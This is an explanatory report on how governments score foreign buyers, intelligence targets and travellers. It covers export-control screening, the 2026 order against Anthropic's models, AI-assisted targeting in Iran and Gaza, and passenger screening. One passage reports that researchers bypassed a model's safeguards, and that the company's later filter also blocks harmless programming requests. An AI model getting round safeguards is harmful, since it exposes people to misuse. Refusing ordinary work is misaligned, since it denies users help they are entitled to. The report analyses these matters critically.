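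The exporter next screens the buyer against the government's Consolidated Screening List, which includes the names on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties to which exports of controlled items need a licence. Name matching works no better here than for sanctions, and it cannot catch an unlisted alias. Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, sold to a customer called Central South CAD Center. The bureau alleged that this was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List, and that Cadence had "reason to know" it. Cadence's lawyers eventually found the connection and worked to drop the customer, but the company kept exporting to an associated entity. Cadence paid $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures.

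If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which reviews the application with other departments. The bureau processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 120 per working day, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year. Applications took 62 days on average, against a statutory benchmark of 90. The bureau called this pace expeditious and noted that a 43-day government shutdown had slowed reviews.

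Senator Elizabeth Warren disagreed in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She pointed out that the average had been 38 days in 2023 and that the bureau had processed 20% fewer applications than in a typical year between 2019 and 2023. She also cited reports that it was holding some routine applications indefinitely. Both accounts can be true, because the average includes only applications that the bureau has finished processing. A later approval doesn't make up for a sale that an exporter lost while waiting.

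### Checks on the buyer

Officials can visit a foreign buyer to find out whether it exists, what it does and whether it still has the goods. The bureau completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. It made 1,786 of them after shipment and only 54 before deciding on a licence. That is about one pre-licence check for every 565 applications, although the counts of checks and applications cover slightly different years.

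A check before shipment can prevent a diversion. If a later check reveals that a machine has disappeared, the buyer may already have passed it on to an army or a weapons laboratory. Officials can punish the seller and refuse the next licence, but they may never recover the machine. The annual report does not give the results of the checks, so readers cannot calculate how often the bureau's suspicions were correct.

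### Additions to the Entity List

The government can also restrict a buyer before anyone applies for a licence. The End-User Review Committee, with members from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments and sometimes the Treasury, decides by majority vote whether to add a party to the Entity List. The bureau explains in the Federal Register (2025) that the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A threat score alone would be a poor substitute for such facts, but it could prompt someone to look for them.

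The bureau added 465 entities in 2023, according to Warren, and 142 in 2025, by its own count. Miller & Chevalier found no additions in the first half of 2026. Warren cited a Reuters report that the government had held off listing more than 100 companies it had already flagged as security risks. If that is right, better detection would not have made the list longer, because officials had already identified more companies than they were willing to list.

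### How much is automated

In the annual report, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the work of licensing officers, investigators and export control officers at embassies but mentions no AI tools of its own. This is weak evidence that it uses no such tools, because Congress set the report's topics and none of them concerns software. Exporters file through an online system, SNAP-R, but that does not mean software assesses the applications. Warren's letter cites reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, may have caused delays by having large numbers of documents reviewed.

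The bureau's known spending plans are mostly for staff. In the 2026 fiscal year it received another $44 million to enforce controls and protect sensitive technology, and it began hiring agents and overseas officers. For 2027 it has asked for a further $215 million, which would more than double the enforcement team and add specialised engineers.

Exporters are probably further ahead with automation. The bureau refers them to vendors that analyse company ownership, and law firms recommend screening software to their clients. As with sanctions, much of the software that affects foreign buyers therefore probably belongs to private companies, and the government may never see the alerts it raises.

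Better software could prevent some of the mistakes described above. It could connect a blocked customer with an associated firm at the same address, add up shareholdings across many companies, or detect when a new buyer orders the same parts as a buyer the bureau has just listed. It could also help officials choose which buyers to visit. With only 54 checks before licensing, officials using a system that ranked all 30,500 applications would check only the top 0.2%.

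The same software could spread other mistakes. A program with a misread rule built in gets every similar shipment wrong, while an employee who misreads the rule may get one wrong. As the sanctions example showed, a false ownership record can restrict a whole group of companies.

Past licence decisions would also be risky training data because policy changes. The bureau reports that it granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List under the Biden administration, mostly for the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei, but only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. A model trained on the earlier decisions would recommend granting licences that officials now refuse. Neither set of decisions shows which buyers were dangerous.

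### Restrictions that follow ownership

Until September 2025, the Entity List generally covered only the parties named on it. A branch of a listed company was restricted too, but a legally separate subsidiary was not, so a listed company could set up a new firm and buy through it. The bureau had to find and list each new firm.

The affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more, alone or together, directly or through other companies. The committee no longer had to consider each subsidiary, although it could make exceptions. The bureau modelled the rule on the Treasury's 50 percent rule for sanctions.

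The Federal Register text includes a worked example. Company A is on the Entity List. It needs a licence for everything the regulations cover, and officials presume they will refuse its applications. Company B is also listed, but it needs a licence only for items on the Commerce Control List, and officials decide case by case. A owns 35% of Company C and B owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so C is restricted under A's stricter terms. C owns half of Company D, so the same terms apply to D.

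The table adds two variations on this example, one with a slightly smaller stake and one with a missing record.

| Who owns Company C | Result for C | Result for D, half owned by C |
|---|---|---|
| A 35%, B 15% | Restricted on A's terms | Restricted on A's terms |
| A 15%, B 35% | Restricted on A's terms | Restricted on A's terms |
| A 35%, B 14% | Not automatically restricted, but a warning sign | Not automatically restricted |
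| A and an unknown share | Exporter must settle the question, obtain a licence or find an exemption | Unclear until someone settles C's status |

As with sanctions, an outdated ownership record near the 50 percent limit can change the result for the whole chain. The export rule also applies the terms of its most restricted owner to the whole company, even if that owner holds only 15 percent, as in the second row.

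The rule also meant that exporters could no longer rely on the Consolidated Screening List alone, because it did not include the unlisted affiliates. Exporters had a duty to find out who owned their customers, and the bureau could hold them strictly liable, even for an honest mistake. If an exporter knew that a listed party owned part of a company but could not determine how much, it had to treat this as a "red flag" and resolve it before shipping. Private companies in countries with poor public registers would often raise this red flag, even if they had done nothing wrong.

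The bureau expected the main Entity List changes to produce only about 170 more licence applications a year. This figure excludes customers that exporters would have to investigate without then applying for a licence, and customers they would drop because investigating them was not worth the cost.

The rule applied for only six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, during trade negotiations in which China agreed to suspend its own restrictions on rare-earth exports. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end date from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, so the suspension is still in force in December 2026. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), a law firm's note of 23 November, confirms the new date.

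Lawyers advise exporters to keep checking ownership even though the Affiliates Rule is suspended. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) goes further and says the red-flag duty still applies. That is hard to reconcile with the suspension, which covers the part of the regulations where the rule added the red flag. An exporter that follows this advice may keep refusing customers under a rule that is not in force.

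### An order to a single company

The bureau can also send one company an "is-informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for particular exports, for instance because there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain them. The bureau does not have to propose a rule, publish it or ask for comments, so it can act quickly if a dangerous shipment is about to leave. But the requirement may take effect before anyone outside the government has tested the reasons for it.

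On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent such a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. Officials made this decision, and there is no evidence that they relied on AI. The case is relevant here because a single order took effect quickly and reached many people.

Anthropic had released two models three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, which shares Fable's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, was for a small group of trusted organisations working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says officials learned of this through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

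Officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models or face licensing restrictions, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026), which relays an Axios report based on one unnamed source. The letter came at 5:21 p.m., took effect immediately, and required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access either model.

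The order did not mention American users, but they lost access too. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), a legal scholar, called the practical effect a "global kill switch".

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the exemption did not cover Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Lutnick publicly confirmed the change.

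### Was the order justified?

Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg's reporters, who also saw the letter, wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing the relevant laws (The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). The two reports may differ only over whether repeating a legal test counts as giving a reason. Fortune (2026) reported that officials privately maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

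Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models found the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model the company tried could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is easy to check because other companies sell some of the models it named.

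Under the decision rule for acting on a weak alert, officials would weigh the harm of withdrawing Fable against the harm of leaving it available while they checked the report. Anthropic said it had deployed the product to hundreds of millions of people. The harm of waiting was the damage attackers could have done with Fable beyond what they could do with other models. If Anthropic's tests are right, that additional damage was close to zero and officials could have waited. If the bypass gave access to the abilities that made Mythos unusual, even a few days' delay might have been dangerous. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which estimate was closer.

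The legal objection was that users of a cloud service only send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers, so they don't receive the model itself. Export-control specialists told Reuters that the regulations do not control this kind of remote access. According to Mondaq, treating an AI model as a controlled item is novel, and so is treating access to it as an export. Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear.

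In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The directive was easier to view with suspicion because the government had put Anthropic on a national-security blacklist earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

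Some problems remained after the government lifted the order. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Many programmers will now have harmless requests blocked because of one disputed report.

### Judging a customer's customers

From 19 November 2026, the bureau required a licence to ship advanced chips to certain data centres, depending on who would use the chips remotely. This addressed remote access through chip shipments rather than by treating the access itself as an export.

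According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country in a group that the US restricts. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation chips can do, added up across all those companies. Linked data centres count as one.

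Suppose each chip provides 16,000 units, so the limit is 750 chips. A data centre in Europe rents 400 chips to a firm with a Chinese parent and another 400 to a firm that a database wrongly lists as Chinese-owned. The supplier counts 800 chips and concludes it needs a licence. With the correct record, it would count 400 and could ship without one under this test. The error about one tenant could delay every customer waiting for the new chips.

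To apply the test, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. It may also need to know what those customers do for others. If a customer from an unrestricted country trains advanced AI models for a Chinese company, that use can also count. The supplier has no contract with most of these firms and has to rely on what the data centre discloses.

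A data centre may refuse to name its customers because the list is confidential, or it may not know who ultimately owns a customer. In either case, the rule presumes that the supplier knows the chips are going to a restricted use, and the supplier needs a licence. Screening software would have to treat a blank field the same as a confirmed Chinese customer.

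## How AI directs intelligence collection and nominates targets

Sanctions and export officials mostly judge people and firms they already know about. Intelligence agencies also use software earlier, to choose where to look and which results an analyst reads. In a war, the same chain of decisions can lead to an air strike.

Errors at the start of this chain are hard to notice because they affect what evidence is collected. If no satellite photographs a site, no new image can show that the old description of it is wrong.

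### From a question to a collection request

Intelligence tasking means deciding which targets to assign sensors, intercepts and analysts to. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, divides the British intelligence process into four functions. Officials set requirements for information, the agencies collect it, assessment bodies analyse it with everything else they hold, and decision-makers receive the finished product. All four go on at once, and what analysts learn changes what the agencies collect next.

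A minister might ask whether a neighbouring state is preparing an attack. Staff can't answer that directly from satellite images, so they break the question into things a sensor could observe, such as fuel trucks at a particular airfield. Requests always outnumber sensors, so someone has to rank the requests. Software can help rank them and then schedule them around orbits and cloud cover.

One sensor can also redirect another, which agencies call tipping and cueing. For example, a wide-area radar satellite detects a ship with its transponder off, and software directs a camera satellite to photograph it. NASA did this openly for years with volcanoes. When another satellite detected unusual heat, software could schedule the Earth Observing-1 satellite to take a picture. A false detection in such a system does little harm, but it uses up a satellite pass that could have gone to something else.

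Software then filters the data the sensors collect. Analysts told Hughes and colleagues that they only have time to use the sources that seem most relevant, and that software could help them consider more. The study cites a Deloitte estimate that AI support for tasks such as transcription and research could save an analyst more than 45 days a year.

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to attack and with which munitions. Military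 Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Because one program handles both intelligence and strike planning, a mistake in the intelligence can carry directly into the strike plan.

### How a ranking keeps an old gap open

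Suppose that two regions, North and South, each have 100 hostile incidents a month. An agency has 100 hours of drone time and, for historical reasons, spends 80 over the North and 20 over the South. The drones detect one incident per hour, so the agency records 80 incidents in the North and 20 in the South. Software that ranks regions by recorded incidents then places the North far above the South.

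If the agency divides the next month's hours in proportion to those records, it will again spend 80 hours and 20 hours, and make 80 and 20 detections. If it favours the leading region more strongly, for instance by dividing the hours in proportion to the square of each count, the gap between the regions grows quickly.

| Month | Hours over North and South, proportional rule | Hours over North and South, squared rule |
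|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 and 20 | 80 and 20 |
| 2 | 80 and 20 | 94 and 6 |
| 3 | 80 and 20 | 99.6 and 0.4 |

The North and the South pose an equal threat throughout. After a year under the proportional rule, the agency has 960 records from the North and 240 from the South, and an analyst could easily take this as strong evidence that the North is more dangerous. A model trained on the records would also learn to rate the North as more dangerous.

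Dividing the incidents by the hours spent watching fixes the example, since both regions then show one incident per hour. This works only if the agency logs its hours and the drones can see equally well in both regions, which they can't if only one is forested. The method also can't produce a rate for a region that gets no hours. An agency therefore has to reserve some collection for low-scoring places, preferably chosen at random. Most of those checks will probably find nothing, which makes them hard to defend when sensors are scarce.

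Hughes and colleagues describe the same loop in general terms. A biased model influences collection, the new data share its bias, and the model then gives its predictions higher confidence scores. They compare this to searching one haystack repeatedly for a needle instead of examining the whole field. They present it as a risk and do not document a case in a particular agency. Concentrating on the North would be right if it were more dangerous, but the agency can't determine that from the raw counts.

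### What gets lost on the way to a decision

The same problem affects reading. If software ranks 10,000 intercepted messages and analysts have time to read only the top 200, they can correct its mistakes about those 200 but can't catch important messages that it ranked too low.

Caveats can also disappear when someone shortens a report. Britain's Butler Review of 2004 found that several key judgements about Iraqi weapons did not properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. A language model that condenses ten reports into a paragraph could create the same problem by leaving out the words "according to one untested source". A second model working from that paragraph would have no way to recover them.

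Software can also count a single source twice. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a warehouse holds missiles, or odds of 1 to 9. A report that is four times as likely if the missiles are there as if they are not raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If a foreign partner passes on the same report in different words, and software treats it as independent, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or 64%, even though the second version contains no new evidence.

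An opposing commander who knows what redirects a satellite can use decoys to trigger it and move the real equipment somewhere else. Camouflage also works against automatic targeting. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that such targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are hidden. According to Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Newer versions may do better, but opponents will adapt to those too.

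Analysts could catch many of these errors by checking each output by hand, but Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this could use up all the time the software had saved.

### What British officials wanted to know

The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports Britain's senior assessment committee, and GCHQ commissioned the Turing Institute study. They wanted to know how analysts should tell ministers and senior officials about uncertainty in intelligence that comes partly or wholly from AI.

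Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and other officials. They also ran an election-security exercise in which 16 senior officials from across government had to make high-stakes decisions using invented but technically plausible results from a machine-learning classifier.

The officials examined these results much more sceptically than they normally examine intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to explain why. They were willing to use it to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for serious action. They also wanted confirmation from sources a person could interpret. Their technical knowledge varied so much that the better-informed participants led the discussion and others dropped out of parts of it. One said afterwards,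 "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

The researchers also concluded that refusing to use AI carries a risk. British standards require assessments to be comprehensive, and an analyst who can't process the available data may miss an important pattern.

They recommended standard wording for the limits of AI-enriched intelligence, and guidance on when analysts should disclose that they used AI. They said reports should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical details available on request. They also proposed training for analysts and decision-makers, short optional briefings before major decisions, and a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence.

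Their scheme for conveying uncertainty is questionable. Analysts would reduce several technical measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, to the model's accuracy and its past consistency. They would then combine those two into one confidence rating, which would feed into the usual terms for probability. This suits a busy minister, but as the airline-passenger example showed, a rating based on accuracy that leaves out the base rate could give false reassurance about the kind of rare threat that ministers worry about most.

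The exercise also measured how comfortable officials felt rather than how well they decided. The researchers expected officials to ask for less assurance as they got used to AI. Familiarity could make them less cautious even if the systems became no more reliable.

### Two systems that scored people

The US National Security Agency's SKYNET program is an early example of scoring people from surveillance data. The Intercept published slides about it in 2015. The program analysed records from about 55 million Pakistani mobile phones to find couriers for al-Qaeda, using features such as travel patterns and frequent SIM card changes.

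The agency had only seven known couriers to test it on. According to the slides, if analysts accepted missing half of the couriers, one version wrongly flagged 0.18% of other people, and a version with more training examples wrongly flagged 0.008%. In a population of 55 million, those rates amount to 99,000 and 4,400 people. If there were 100 real couriers, the better version would find 50 of them, and about 1% of its alerts would be correct.

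One of the people with the highest SKYNET scores was Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Journalists who interview militants travel to the same places and talk to the same people as couriers. The slides document a use of machine learning and its errors, but they do not show that the United States killed anyone because of a SKYNET score.

Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham (2024), writing in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that the army used a system called Lavender in the war in Gaza. They said it rated how likely residents were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people. According to the officers, a check of a sample found errors in about 10% of cases, and the army then approved wide use of the system anyway. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm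 that it was a man, a pace at which one officer could review all 37,000 names in about five weeks of full-time work.

The Israeli military denied this, saying that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts have to examine each target independently. The two accounts differ on what the software did and how carefully people checked its output, and the military has not released records that would show which is correct.

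If the alleged 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. That is roughly 0.16% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, close to the false-positive rate of SKYNET's weaker version. Lavender's alerts would still have been correct far more often than SKYNET's, because militants made up a much larger share of the population it screened.

Even 90% precision would not settle whether to strike. The rule for acting on an alert assumed that acting does harm only if the suspect is innocent. According to Abraham's sources, the army often bombed men at home and at times accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. Bystanders die whether or not the identification is correct. If B is the harm to them, the bar becomes:

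act only if P > (H + B) / (H + L)

Once B is as large as L, the loss the strike would prevent, the bar in this formula reaches 100% and no score can clear it, so a better score can't make up for too many bystanders. The law of war does not use this formula. Its test is whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

### What is known about AI in the strikes on Iran

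The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in March that his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools" and that people made the final decisions about what to attack and when. Stanley's description of Maven also covered its use in Iran.

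The number of targets the software proposed is less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts it at roughly 1,000 on the first day, while Military Times refers to hundreds of strike coordinates. Both rely on earlier press reports, not an official count. The military kept using Claude during the campaign despite its dispute with Anthropic over contract limits.

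A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers could have spent longer on each one, because several people can work at once and many of the sites had been on lists for years. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites usually come from a list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine.

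### Why a school was on the target list

On the first day, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, according to a CNN account carried by KEYT.

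The New York Times (2026) reported that the school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, on a site that had once been part of their base. A wall went up between the school and those buildings some time between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 the school had its own website.

The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years late. People reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the record. Central Command then drew up the coordinates from the outdated data.

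The targeting software issued repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to a CNN report relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Three sources told CNN that senior officers bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. An optional procedure called target vetting also checks the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for the school.

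Accounts differ most on the role of AI. Albergotti's sources, mainly former military officials, blamed the people who built the target lists and argued that AI would probably have caught the mistake. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings, so a simple internet search might have caught it too. Bloomberg later reported that the Pentagon's investigators listed over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and old imagery among the causes. According to Focus.ua's *Провал розвідки і технологій*, a Ukrainian summary of that report, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the source data and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

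These accounts are compatible if the staff relied on the software for a check it did not do. This would be a form of automation bias, and the mistake would lie in how people used Maven, not in its calculations.

| What went wrong | Type of failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The database still listed the school as a military site | Stale data | Several outlets, citing officials |
| The 2019 note never reached the database | Unconnected systems | The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times |
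| Officers bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Human decision | Three unnamed sources, speaking to CNN |
| Staff expected Maven to find outdated intelligence | Misplaced trust in AI | People familiar with the inquiry, speaking to Bloomberg |
| Software misidentified the school or chose it unprompted | AI error | None made public |

Most of this evidence comes from unnamed officials because the Pentagon has not published its findings. By 11 March, a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that a formal investigation had begun. Central Command received the investigators' findings in April, and in May Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In the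 autumn, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections. It was still unpublished on 26 November. Both chambers of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the attack on the school and that it was a war crime, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had acted recklessly by not confirming that the building was a military target. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose, but the mission's finding does not depend on intent because it concerns a known risk that the attackers failed to check.

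### Do these systems reduce civilian harm?

Supporters argue that such systems let commanders act before an enemy moves and consider far more information than any staff could read, and so make fewer mistakes. People do make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

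Speed matters most against targets that can move, such as a missile launcher. The school had been in the same place for years, and finding its website would have taken minutes. Even if officers believed a commander was inside and might leave, such a short check would have delayed them very little.

A stronger argument is that software could check every site on a target list against maps, business listings and recent images, and send any conflict to a person. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck intelligence and look for reasons to remove a site from the list. But at Minab the platform had already warned officers that their intelligence was old, and another alert helps only if someone has the time and authority to stop the strike. Focus.ua reports that Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team reviewed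 the Minab site before the strike.

Greater accuracy can also come with more deaths if the number of strikes grows faster than accuracy improves. Suppose a slow campaign strikes 2,000 targets and 1% of them are mistakes, while a faster one strikes 13,000 and 0.5% are mistakes. The error rate halves, but the number of mistaken strikes rises from 20 to 65. So far, the Iran war has not supported the argument that a faster campaign might save lives by ending a war sooner. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking US forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.

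Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, said that such harm often comes from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up these errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. He was more concerned about whether anyone checks the results afterwards than about whether a person or a machine makes the decision. To find out whether AI reduces civilian deaths, a military would have to investigate a sample of its strikes, with and without AI support, and count the mistakes in each group. The Pentagon has published no such comparison for Iran.

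## How travellers, visa holders and researchers are scored as threats

Border, immigration and research agencies also judge people by their contacts, journeys and records, often before there is evidence of a crime. The consequences are usually milder than those of a military strike, but they affect many more people. Passenger screening covers nearly everyone who flies into the United States or the European Union.

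These systems assign people a category, such as "needs further examination", more often than a number, which few are known to give. The category also counts as a threat score. Most documented systems match names against lists or apply written rules.

| System | Inputs | Rule or model | Output and possible consequence | Known error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Targeting System (US) | Travel, police and intelligence records | List matching and written rules | Flag for an officer, then questioning, search or refusal of entry | No known public figure |
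| Terrorist watchlist (US) | Nominations by agencies | Officials' judgement of "reasonable suspicion" | Extra screening or a flight ban | Only a partial audit from 2009 |
| Quiet Skies (US, ended 2025) | Travel records and intelligence | Written rules | Extra screening, observation by air marshals | Reportedly no threats among about 5,000 people |
| Passenger-record screening (EU) | Airline bookings | List matching and fixed criteria | Manual review, then possible police checks | Reviewers rejected 81% to 84% of flags |
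| Visa review (US State Department) | Social media and news reports, according to the press | Reportedly AI, type undisclosed | Loss of a visa | No known public figure |
| Research vetting (Pentagon) | Researchers' affiliations and funding | Undisclosed | Conditions on a grant, or refusal | No known public figure |

### Written rules at the US border

US Customs and Border Protection runs the Automated Targeting System, the software that helped officers turn away the Jordanian traveller in 2003. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017), it is a "decision support tool" that compares data on travellers, cargo and vehicles with law enforcement and intelligence records. An officer decides how to respond to anything the system flags.

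According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment Automated Targeting System (ATS)*, the system's rules come from officers' experience, trends in suspicious activity, police cases and raw intelligence. A rule for cargo might flag a product that rarely comes from the country on the shipping documents. A rule for travellers might combine a route, a method of payment and a short stay. Because raw intelligence can be wrong, a single bad tip could become a rule that flags harmless people until someone reviews it.

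Travellers are unlikely to discover such a mistake. A 2010 Department of Homeland Security regulation (*Privacy Act of 1974*, 2010) exempted the system's records from parts of the Privacy Act, the main US law on government files about individuals. In Just Security, a law and policy journal, critics argue that agencies too often use these risk rules in discriminatory ways. Outsiders can't test that claim or the government's defence without figures on whom the rules flag and what officers then find.

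The terrorist watchlist works differently because officials make the judgement and the software mainly looks for matches. Agencies nominate people they reasonably suspect of involvement in terrorism. CBS News reported in 2023 that the list had grown to about two million people. In a 2009 audit, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI failed to nominate suspects in 15% of the terrorism investigations in the sample, and failed to remove people from the list in 8% of the closed cases. The audit is too old to show how accurate the list is now, but it found human errors in both directions, so making the list longer or shorter would not have fixed them.

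Quiet Skies covered people who were not on the watchlist. The Transportation Security Administration used rules in the Automated Targeting System to choose passengers for extra screening, and air marshals secretly watched some of them, noting details such as whether they fidgeted or slept. According to the Boston Globe, which revealed the programme in 2018, officials told Congress that marshals had watched some 5,000 US citizens over several months and found nobody who needed further scrutiny.

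If that is right, the rules almost certainly had very low precision, because finding no threats among 5,000 people makes a true rate above about 0.06% unlikely. A marshal can't see a plan that a passenger doesn't act on, so some real threats may have looked harmless, and watching someone sleep on a plane was a poor way to check an alert. Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2020 that the programme had no adequate way to measure its effectiveness. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended it in June 2025, saying it cost about $200 million a year and had not stopped a single terrorist attack.

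### What European reviewers rejected

The European Union has published better figures. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send their booking details, called passenger name records, to a national passenger information unit before each flight to or from the EU. All but one of the member states in the Commission's 2020 review had extended this to flights within the EU.

The unit's software compares the records with police databases and with fixed criteria. Examples in a European Commission working document (2020) include booking through an agency that traffickers use, choosing a route that is longer and more expensive than necessary, and packing luggage that doesn't fit the length of the stay. The criteria are meant to find people the police do not already know.

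A staff member must then review every match. The Commission reported what share of passengers the software flagged and what share reviewers passed on to the police or another authority. The table shows these shares as numbers per million passengers.

| Year | Flagged by software | Passed on after review | Rejected by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,500 (0.25%) | 400 (0.04%) | 2,100, or 84% of flags |
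| 2019 | 5,900 (0.59%) | 1,100 (0.11%) | 4,800, or 81% of flags |

The EU's highest court later summarised these figures as showing that at least five in six matches were wrong in both years. That is correct for 2018, but the 2019 share was slightly lower.

Reviewers passed people on because they thought another authority should examine them, and the Commission did not report how many turned out to be criminals, so these percentages do not measure the system's precision. If many were innocent, precision was below 19% even in 2019. Reviewers may also have cleared some real offenders. The European Commission's *On the review of Directive 2016/681* (2020) acknowledges that countries' statistics are not fully standardised, so the change from 2018 to 2019 may partly reflect different ways of counting.

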